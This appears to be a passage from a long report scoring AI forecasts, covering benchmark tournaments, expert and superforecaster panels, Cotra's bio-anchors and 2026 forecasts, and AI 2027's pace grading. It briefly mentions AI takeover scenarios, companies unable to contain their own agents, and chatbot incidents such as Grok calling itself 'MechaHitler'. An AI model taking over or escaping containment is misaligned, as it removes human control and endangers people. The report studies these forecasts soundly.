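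Hypermind's software limited how wide an interval people could enter, which made some forecasts look more confident than the forecasters were. That doesn't explain the whole miss. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score with no limit on interval width. The actual 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that 2026 forecast.

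Steinhardt had been surprised himself, so in July 2022 he registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The best scores by then were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, which fell near the middle of his forecast ranges, at the 41st and 66th percentiles (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). The combined forecast on Metaculus did slightly better than his.

The Hypermind group did well on MATH that year but missed badly on MMLU again. Its median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out in advance that combining two existing methods would probably reach about 74%. One forecaster later said they had skipped the MMLU question in another tournament because they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Outsiders are sometimes forecasting benchmark results that people inside a company have already seen.

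### Experts and superforecasters

A superforecaster is someone with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments on general questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces the method of identifying them to a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, which showed that scoring forecasts can identify people who predict much better than simple baselines. Superforecasters had practiced mostly on politics and world events, so it wasn't obvious that they would do as well on AI.

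The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this in 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology, who answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened on three language benchmarks:

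| Benchmark | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

When a question about the International Mathematical Olympiad was included, the averages were 24.6% and 9.7%. Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it by much more.

Part of the experts' lead may have come from reading the news sooner. Minerva appeared just before the first round of answers was due, and Steinhardt notes that the experts may simply have heard about it in time. The superforecasters initially gave only a 5% chance that MATH scores would exceed 55% in 2024. The questions also overlap a lot, since a better language model tends to raise all of these scores together, so the experts' four good results should be counted as one.

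The climate questions give another reason not to credit the experts with special insight. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and the climate experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. They may just have been more optimistic about the technology they work on.

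Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as someone at the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But the typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the trend will continue". These rules were hard to beat because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly.

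### Why the median beats most of its members

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, by about one standard deviation. It found weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, and no evidence that it beat extrapolating the trend. Metaculus reported a more favourable result from its own evaluation, in which its combined forecasts clearly outperformed naive baselines on its AI questions.

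The arithmetic is easiest to see with an average, although the tournament used medians. If each forecaster's squared error is σ² on average, and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* forecasts has an expected squared error of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

Averaging forecasts removes the mistakes that people make separately but leaves those they share. With 100 forecasters and unrelated errors, the typical error of the average is a tenth of one person's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is still 71%, and adding thousands more people would hardly reduce it. An outdated figure on a survey form and a common belief that revenue can't grow fivefold in a year are both shared mistakes. This is why 421 people could be so far off on revenue while doing well on most benchmarks.

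### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a permanent panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Every month it surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel, and a sample of the public, how long METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

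All three are below even the slowest trend line. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the 255 days to 31 December means doubling about every 216 days, while METR's slowest doubling time for the 50% horizon is 196 days. The 80% horizon would reach 3.7 hours by the end of the year at the 196-day pace and 5.8 hours at the 131-day pace.

The starting value was also out of date again. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, before the survey closed, so anyone who answered in April didn't have that result. The best models should have passed all three medians by late September, according to the earlier rule of thumb that links the Epoch index to the 80% horizon. The forecasts already look too low, but final scoring won't be possible until the year ends and there is a measurement that METR considers reliable.

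The longer-range forecasts fall even further below the trend. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Even at METR's slowest doubling time, the horizon would reach eight hours in August 2027. Together, the experts' two medians imply that the horizon would take nearly three years to double after 2026, although medians from different questions needn't describe any one person's view. There are respectable arguments for a slowdown, but one that large would be a drastic break with the past. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts this time, the reverse of 2022.

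Summaries of forecasting panels can mislead even when the data are sound. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its LEAP panel, it reported a 28% chance of a scenario in which AI progresses slowly. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that respondents had only judged which of three scenarios would best match reality. Someone can choose the slow scenario as the closest match without expecting most of its details to come true. The institute agreed to correct the wording.

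The AI Digest survey for 2026 closed on 25 January, and the organisers don't appear to have published even a provisional score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls for many more such tournaments on events six to 24 months away, with separate records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets.

### Which way groups err

Group forecasts of benchmark scores were much too low in 2022, roughly right in 2025 and probably too low again in 2026. The improvement in 2025 more likely came from different people answering than from forecasters learning from earlier surprises, since the 2026 panel had seen even more surprises and still forecast below the trend. The AI Digest respondents followed AI closely and mostly expected enormous changes within a few years, so their forecasts were more likely to be accurate in a year of fast progress. This is only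 a guess, and respondents with short and long timelines scored about the same, which counts against it.

Even these respondents were far too low on revenue, which is more striking than the same miss from a panel of sceptics, but it is only one number from one year. The forecasts for public concern and climate technology were too high, and so was one from Steinhardt's forecasters. They expected image-recognition systems to score 70.4% on pictures altered to fool them, and the best system scored 66.6%. Raising every group forecast by a fixed amount to correct for past underestimates would therefore be a mistake. There is a decent case for raising forecasts of benchmark scores when they fall below the trend, and a weaker one for doing so with revenue.

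An individual's forecast should be compared with the group's median on the same question from about the same date. The date matters because one announcement, such as that of o3, can change everyone's answers within a day. Matching the median over a long series of questions is a good result, since most members of a group don't manage it. But when the whole group made the same mistake on a question, a forecaster may be able to beat the median just by extending the trend from an up-to-date figure.

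## How accurate have Ajeya Cotra's forecasts been?

Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey and had been publishing forecasts for four years before she entered it. Her forecasts range from a long-range estimate of when machines will match people to a set that closes on 31 December 2026. She has publicly scored much of her record herself, so her mistakes are unusually easy to find.

### The biological anchors report

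In 2020 Cotra forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by estimating how much computing it would take to train a human-level system and when that much would be available. GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, had taken about 10²³ calculations to train. For a human-level system, she took a weighted average of several guesses from biology, which she called anchors. She based some on the computing power of the human brain and varied how far ahead the system would have to plan, from seconds to years. The highest, about 10⁴⁵, was the number of calculations in the brains of all animals over evolutionary history. She then projected how fast the computing available for training would grow, based on company spending, how much computing a dollar buys and the efficiency of the algorithms. In her projection, the available computing reached the required amount in the 2050s.

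Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, compares these inputs with what happened, using a report card that John Crox compiled in 2025 from Epoch AI's data. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, so she more or less foresaw the construction of giant data centres. But she expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and they became about 3 times as efficient. With some smaller errors in the same direction, she predicted that effective compute (the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap.

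A tenfold increase takes about 22 months at the predicted pace and just under 12 at the actual one. Twelve such increases, roughly the number Alexander has in mind, would therefore take 12 years instead of 22. Similarly, when Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, the estimated date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra based her figure for algorithms mainly on one paper about image recognition, which reported that the computing needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. She assumed slower progress than this because researchers can tune a system for a narrow test more easily than for general ability. That adjustment was in the wrong direction and explains roughly a third of her error on algorithms. The rest came from the evidence she started with, since later research found much faster progress on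 hard tasks, where there is more left to improve, than on easy ones. She had told readers that she spent less time on this input than on the other main ones.

Her critics at the time had mixed success. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, expected researchers to find a new approach well before the 2050s and make the calculation irrelevant. His shorter timeline may prove right, but so far progress has come mostly from the approach that Cotra extrapolated. The blogger Nostalgebraist came closer to identifying the actual fault. He complained that an elaborate model depended on one or two weakly supported inputs, and mentioned the algorithm figure almost as an aside. Two years later, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that the model used single values where it needed ranges, which made its answer look too certain. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early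 as those Alexander now considers typical.

Alexander's judgment of the inputs is more convincing than his judgment of the date. AGI hasn't arrived, so he can only compare Cotra's forecast of the 2050s with what other people expect now (and by 2022 she had already moved her own estimate to 2040). A forecast can also match current opinion by luck. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used a simpler comparison with the brain around 2000 and predicted AGI in the late 2020s. Hans Moravec had used the same idea in 1988 to predict 2010, then changed his answer to 2040. Comparisons with the brain have produced all of these dates, so one of them looking good is only weak evidence for the method.

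### Third place for 2025

Ajeya Cotra registered her survey answers on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3. In her January 2026 review, she writes that her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where o3 raised the top score just after she answered. She did reasonably well on OpenAI's risk ratings and somewhat overestimated public concern about AI.

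Her large mistake was on revenue. She forecast $17 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, but by her figures the result was $30.5 billion. The group's median forecast was $16 billion, so she was only slightly closer than the median on this question, although she ranked third overall.

She first thought she had confused annualized revenue with the year's total, which did come out close to $17 billion. But she rejected that explanation because she had probably just multiplied the survey's outdated starting figure by a factor that seemed sensible. That factor was about 3.8, which would have given $24 billion from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, so the outdated figure explains a little over half of the miss. Her third place is a good result, though it rests on ten scored questions about a single year.

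### The forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra published a new set of forecasts with percentiles, which make them easier to judge than most blog predictions. The last column gives the latest values as of late November.

| Forecast for 31 December 2026 | Median or probability | 20th to 80th percentile | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon reported by METR | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | At least 16 hours (8 May); about a working week (20 November, second-hand) |
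| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 | not given | 166 (GPT-6 Astra, released in September) |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | $60 to $300 billion | About $135 billion without xAI (July and September, unaudited) |
| Five tasks at about 80% each | 4 of 5 | not given | 2 done, 1 probably done (13 August) |
| Five harder tasks at about 20% each | 1 of 5 | not given | 1 disputed, 4 not done (13 August) |
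| Full automation of AI research | 10% | not applicable | Has not happened |

Two more forecasts depend on opinion polls in December. Cotra expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's main problem, up from 1% a year earlier. She also expected optimists about AI to outnumber pessimists by four percentage points.

The revenue figure is the sum of two press estimates. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion on 29 September. If both are roughly right, the total is well inside Cotra's range, but her median was too low again, even though she had just examined the same mistake. She may have miscalculated, because she described $110 billion as about a fivefold increase from $30.5 billion when it is 3.6 times as much. A fivefold increase would have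 been about $150 billion. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so audited accounts should eventually replace at least one of the press figures.

### Birthday parties and theorems

In *hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra scored her ten task forecasts as of 13 August, with help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

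| Area | Task at about 80% | Status | Task at about 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story | Close | Make a film of festival quality, over ten minutes long | Not done |
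| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a game as good as a classic of its kind | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

AI progress exceeded Cotra's forecasts most in mathematics. Several AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad in July, and agents settled more than a dozen open research questions with proofs or counterexamples that software could check. But some readers doubted that an agent could explain such a result well enough to write the paper, so Cotra says her forecast about research was beaten only "in spirit". At Slay the Spire, a card game, agents using software built specially for it won six of ten games on the easiest setting and none of 21 two levels up. Cotra is sure that no AI had planned a whole wedding, because she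 would have heard about it.

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the number of finished tasks alone doesn't show this. If each task was equally likely to be finished in any week of the year, her probabilities imply 3.7 finished tasks by 13 August. AI had finished three or four, depending on how the mathematics paper is counted. Her conclusion is more plausible if tasks tend to be finished late in the year, as models improve, because her probabilities would then imply fewer by August. She also acknowledges that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most work.

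### Full automation of AI research

For this forecast, Cotra counts AI research as fully automated if firing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would slow progress on benchmarks by less than 25%. In August she described a similar milestone, the point at which the company would be better off losing its technical staff than its AI agents.

OpenAI reports that in an October survey, its researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. Full automation would require agents worth the whole team. Staff also credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. At Anthropic, METR found people still in control of research but saw signs that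 fully autonomous work would "play a larger role soon", The Indian Express reports. Full automation by the end of December therefore looks very unlikely. If it doesn't happen, that would fit a forecast of 10%, but it would fit 1% or 30% nearly as well.

### The forecast she withdrew

Cotra based her time-horizon forecast on METR's long-run trend. METR had measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes, and horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which gives just under 20 hours at the end of 2026. She raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Other people who knew the measure well expected something similar. In an informal poll about the same year-end value, about a dozen METR staff gave an average probability of 68% that it would exceed 16 hours and 29% that it would exceed 32, which suggests a median a little above 20.

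By early March she had abandoned her 24-hour forecast. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours, so the horizon would need to double only once in almost eleven months to reach 24. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) didn't take the 12 hours literally, because METR's interval was very wide, and relied more on the results for individual tasks. METR estimated that 19 of the software tasks in its set would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Outside METR's tests, agents had produced a web browser and a C compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run. Such projects would take a person weeks or months, and the results were imperfect but better than most people had expected.

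Her new guess was that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Getting from 12 hours to 100 by then requires a doubling about every 108 days, which is faster than METR's trend since 2023 but slower than its trend since 2024. The guess still depends heavily on the estimate for Opus 4.6. If that model's true horizon was at the bottom of its interval, about 5 hours, the same pace would lead to only about 44 hours.

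Cotra had a good reason to revise her forecast even before Opus 4.6 came out. In late January, two weeks after she made it, METR moved to a larger task set, which raised its time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11% and cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Extending the trend to 31 December gives 26 hours with the old numbers, which is close to her forecast, and 45 hours with the new ones.

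### Can agents split a long task into short ones?

Cotra also argued that the time horizon might stop being meaningful beyond a few weeks of work. People can't usefully divide an hour of debugging among several colleagues, because each step depends on the result of the last. They can divide an eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, only awkwardly. But a month-long project often goes faster when different people build different parts, and almost every project that takes years consists of smaller pieces. Very few long tasks can't be divided this way, though proving a difficult mathematical conjecture may be one.

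If that holds for AI too, agents that can dependably do 80-hour tasks could take on projects of any size. Some would act as managers and divide up the work, while others completed the parts and kept careful records. The time horizon could then rise sharply without a similar improvement in the underlying models, and forecasters couldn't use past trends to predict when. One of Cotra's colleagues suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team instead of one person.

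She doubted that this would fully work. People on a big project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing six months of work so cleanly that nobody needs to might itself take two months. Even if the work could be divided this way, an agent that succeeds at 80-hour tasks half the time would have about a one in 34 million chance of getting all 25 tasks in a person's 2,000-hour working year right on the first attempt. But if something can reliably detect failures, the agents can try again, and each task takes two attempts on average. So the argument depends heavily on whether agents can check their own work.

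The evidence so far fits that condition. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks with easily checked results as on METR's set. Cotra had likewise thought that agents were already past 100 hours on very precisely specified software. Agents do much worse when they have to find new ideas. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a July test in which six models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, tried to speed up a small language model's training, which volunteers had already made very fast. METR estimated the budget above which people would get more improvement for the money than each model. Even for the best model, it was only $3,300, or 22 hours of human work at the assumed wage of $150 an hour. The test didn't include teams of agents that divide the work, but it gives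 little support to the hope that more agent effort will keep producing progress on a hard project.

### Why the index forecast held up

Cotra's forecast for the Epoch index needed no such revision. When she wrote, the best score was 154 and had recently been rising by 15.5 points a year. At that rate, it would reach 169 at the end of December. The trend predicted 164 by early September, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. If the index keeps rising at roughly its usual pace, her forecast will be within a couple of points of the result.

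In May, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Claude Mythos Preview, which had alarmed people with its position on METR's chart, was not far off trend on the Epoch index. But staying on the index's trend already implies very fast growth in time horizons. By the earlier rule of thumb of five points to a doubling, 15.5 points a year means the 80% horizon grows more than eightfold a year. A sharp rise in time horizons while the index stays on trend is therefore not strong evidence that software agents leapt ahead of AI in general in 2026.

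Cotra's forecasts for the index and the time horizon assumed different speeds. A rise of 15 index points corresponds to three doublings of the 80% horizon. If the 50% horizon grows in step, it would go from 4 hours 49 minutes to about 39 hours, rather than the 24 she forecast. The discrepancy arises largely because she extended the index at its pace since 2024 but the time horizon at roughly its pace since 2019. On METR's older tasks, horizons had doubled every 109 days since 2024, and extending that pace would have given her about 62 hours. That is probably too high, but 24 hours was low compared with forecasts that gave weight to recent progress.

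### Can anyone still settle the time-horizon forecast?

Nobody could have settled this with METR's January tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks take a person at least 16 hours, and that METR's interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. A result of "at least 16 hours" can refute a forecast of 10 hours, but it can't distinguish 24 from 100. METR staff in the informal poll had given only about a 60% chance that the year-end question would have a clear answer.

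Cotra forecast the longest horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. She knew that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours, and she accepted in advance that these would change the mix of tasks. Her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to measure precisely, with a true value of perhaps 40 hours. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced on 20 November are therefore a fair way to score her forecast, even though they are not the tasks she was looking at in January.

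*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can complete work on those tasks that takes a person about a week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If a week means 40 hours, Cotra's original median was clearly too low and the result is near the top of her range. Her revised guess may turn out too high, because doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours at Astra's release in September gives about 85 hours at the end of December. Even that value would count only if METR tested a newer model by then.

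## How accurate have Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's forecasts been?

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland are best known for forecasts written as stories, unlike Cotra, who mostly forecasts numbers. Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project after working at OpenAI, wrote the 2021 essay about 2026, and he and Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027* with others. They also publish median dates for when AI will take over coding and research, and have moved those dates earlier or later by a year or more at a time.

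### The 2021 essay

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* one year at a time, imagining 2022, then taking that year as given to imagine 2023, and so on. He warned that he had made a lot of it up and fully expected reality to diverge quickly. He also challenged anyone who held the mistakes against him to produce an equally detailed and more accurate story that they had written in 2021.

Kokotajlo did best on the order in which the technology would develop. He told Collier that he just kept asking what the obvious next step was. He expected companies to train a text-predicting model to hold conversations, then let it write notes to itself and search the web before answering. Later they would combine several models that check one another's work, which he called "bureaucracies". Today's reasoning models and agent scaffolds use much the same idea.

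| Claim | Year in the essay | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models run for longer before they answer | 2025 | o1 appeared in September 2024, and others followed in 2025 | Right |
| Revenue can repay training costs within about a year | 2023 | OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $2 billion | Right |
| Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | 2026 | Billions do, according to Kokotajlo | Right, but too low |
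| The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | 2024 | The US restricted exports in late 2022 | Right but misdated |
| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | 2025 | Meta's Cicero did in 2022, against people who didn't know it was an AI | Right but misdated |
| Companies create agents by training them on games | 2025–2026 | They used mathematics, coding and web research tasks | Wrong |
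| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | The shortage got worse | Wrong |
| Chatbots have already won most of their likely users | 2024 | Use kept growing | Wrong |
| AI propaganda divides the internet into political territories | 2024–2026 | No such division appeared | Wrong |

The claim about personal assistants, covered earlier, counts as correct. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* jokes that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists three exceptions: the date for chip controls, the date for Diplomacy, and the propaganda. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, also worked on *AI 2027*. The table shows errors that he doesn't list.

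Several of Kokotajlo's mistakes about technology were underestimates of progress. In the essay, models that write notes to themselves still tend to drift into gibberish in 2024, but o1 made the method work that year. Kokotajlo also started from Cotra's forecast for algorithms and sped it up by about half. He expected training a large model in 2025 to need a tenth of the computing it had needed in 2020, a gain of about 1.6 times a year. At the actual rate of about three times a year, the gain over five years would be more than 200-fold. He therefore underestimated algorithmic progress, as Cotra had, though by less.

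### Claims without numbers

Kokotajlo told Collier that his claims about chip factories were "insufficiently quantitative" to judge precisely, and much of the essay has the same problem. He wrote that in 2024 nobody would train anything "substantially bigger" than the models of the year before. Collier counts this as a miss because some bigger models appeared, and Kokotajlo agreed. But Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far*, counts the same sentence among the essay's most impressive hits. A numerical forecast would probably have settled the disagreement. The essay does give a number for the largest training run up to 2024, 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, and one of Spicer's readers pointed to xAI's Grok-2, at about 3 × 10²⁵, as a good match.

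The propaganda claim is even harder to score. Kokotajlo says he basically missed, but also that the effect could be close to zero or as large as he predicted without anyone noticing. The concrete parts of the story are easier to check. No Christian coalition built its own email client, social network and payment system, and Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election, which the essay has her winning.

Spicer graded every claim he could find about the years 2022 to 2024:

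| Year | Totally correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Totally incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

That makes 19 of 35 correct, but the share falls from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. Spicer thought the technical claims were generally more accurate than those about society. His grades are preliminary and not fully independent, since he spent roughly an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland.

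Even so, 54% is a very good result for a story written more than a year before ChatGPT. Hypermind's paid forecasters, who made their predictions in the same month, badly underestimated progress in mathematics. The comparison is loose because Kokotajlo gave no benchmark scores, but he described the period more accurately than they did.

The essay stops just before the boldest part of Kokotajlo's forecast. In a December 2022 comment, he wrote that his unfinished chapter for 2027 had AI taking over the world, and that his median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) when he wrote the essay was about 2029. He thought many readers who expected AGI much later had agreed with the essay without noticing where the story was going. The good grades therefore apply only to the first part of a longer forecast, whose most important part is still unresolved.

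### *AI 2027* and the pace multiplier

Lifland told the podcaster Daniel Filan in August 2026 that the group wrote *AI 2027* because they thought there were no good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through (Filan 2026, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*). In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain has a superhuman coder by March 2027, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineers can do, much faster and more cheaply. AI then automates the rest of AI research and becomes superintelligent within the year.

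The title *AI 2027* misled many people, including several newspapers. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that 2027 was the authors' modal year, meaning they gave it a higher chance than any other single year. A forecaster can do that and still think the event will probably come later. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the start of an explosion in AI research was 2028, and Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. If neither milestone arrives in 2027, the scenario will be wrong, but both medians may still be accurate.

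In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 by estimating a pace multiplier. In its simplest form, this is the time an event took in the story divided by the time it took in reality. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months after the scenario's publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six to seven months. That gives a pace of about 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the exact days. The range is wide because the period measured is so short.

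In the story, AI takes over AI research over the course of 2027, which begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. Dividing those figures by a pace of 0.65 produces a new forecast of 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 and mid-2029, the dates the group gives. The group then moves these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expects training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly.

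The largest misses went in different directions:

| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of year | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 72% when the scenario was written. It then rose by 2.5 points, about a fifth of the 13 points predicted. The AI Digest respondents were also too optimistic about this test, but by less. The scenario's revenue forecast was much more accurate than the survey's. It used later information and covered one company instead of three, but a miss of about 10% is still good.

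Uplift to AI research also fell behind the story. The group now thinks it overestimated how much AI was helping at the start of 2025, so its estimate for the end of the year was close to its original estimate for the beginning. The largest training run may have fallen behind too, because the group doubts that anyone had done a substantially larger one than that of GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025.

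### Which average?

Overall, the group estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's speed. But this figure depends on how the group combined 15 predictions, seven of which were about computing power. It averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

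For example, suppose that all seven computing predictions come true on schedule, while eight others, two in each of four categories, progress at half the predicted speed. The average over predictions is (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5)/15, or 73%. For the same outcomes, the average over categories is (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 60%.

The group defends using the category average by saying that its main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing. That choice seems sensible, but it still matters a great deal.

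 At 65% of the scenario's speed, the superhuman coder would arrive in March 2028, and at 84% in July 2027.

### One time horizon, two paces

The AI Futures Project gives two paces for METR's 80% time horizon, 1.04 and 0.66. Both use the same measurements, but they differ because the graph the authors shared in 2025 contained an error, and its curve rose faster than their model implied.

To correct this, the group picked a central simulation from the model's runs with a superhuman coder in March 2027. In February 2026, the time horizon was slightly ahead of schedule against that curve (1.04) but a third too slow against the published graph (0.66). The 1.04 is the better test of the model, but 0.66 is the fairer score for the public forecast because readers saw the graph.

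The higher figure may not last. The corrected curve reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The press report on METR's November tests put the best models at about a week. If that means 40 hours at 50% success, the success curve from the section on trend lines, with steepness 1, gives an 80% horizon of about 10 hours, a twelfth of the 120 hours predicted. The shortfall would be far larger on the group's newer model, where a trajectory at the speed of *AI 2027* reaches about a year by the end of 2026.

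Naam uses the companies' internal data to argue that AI is falling further behind the scenario every month on real research tasks, but he also calls many of the forecasters' predictions "stunningly accurate".

### The later gradings

The group raised its estimate twice in the summer of 2026. A July note puts the pace at about 75%, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives 70% to 90% as of 16 August. Part of that rise may come from a change in what they counted. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified, and some predictions about computing. Removing expired predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but it means the earlier 65% and the new 70–90% are not directly comparable.

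The story's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", matched events closely. The next section, "China Wakes Up", did not, because it has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and giving them priority for computing power. Lifland and colleagues think they would have heard if that had happened. But the story was close on how far Chinese models would trail the best American ones, predicting six months when the actual gap was about seven.

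They were too optimistic about security. In the story, OpenBrain can by now defend itself against criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees. The group doubts that Anthropic or OpenAI is that secure, since neither can reliably contain its own agents. Its largest numerical error was on public attention to AI, where its chosen survey shows no increase. The group wonders whether it picked the wrong survey, and it may have, but the AI Digest respondents also expected more public concern than there was.

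### Who does the grading?

Kokotajlo and Lifland grade their own forecasts, which could bias the results in their favor. They choose which sentences count as predictions and decide whether an event is close enough to what they predicted. In February they chose a lower average than they could have and published the others, which suggests that they weren't trying to flatter themselves. They also published a spreadsheet of the individual estimates, so readers can calculate a different average.

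They have more room to be generous when they grade the story's wording. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as some from 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die. In July 2025 xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The group lists this as a possible counterexample, but notes that the scenario had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked, and leaves the matter open. One reader of the grading complained that the scenario never defined how often companies would have to update a model for "frequently" to be true. *AI 2027* also has no predictions for several newer tests that the group now considers more important, because they didn't exist yet. Second Thoughts described the same problem for benchmarks in general.

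Outside graders can be generous too. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) lists many parallels between the story and events up to April 2026. The best is that Claude Mythos Preview became very good at hacking as a side effect of getting better at code, just as OpenBrain's model does. In a weaker parallel, the story's company sidelines individual employees who sympathise with AI safety, while in reality the US defence secretary declared all of Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a judge blocked the order. FutureSearch treats this as the same political logic, but a reader could just as well call it a miss, since the story's leading company gets on well with the government. FutureSearch admits that it can't measure how many details were right.

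### Median dates that moved both ways

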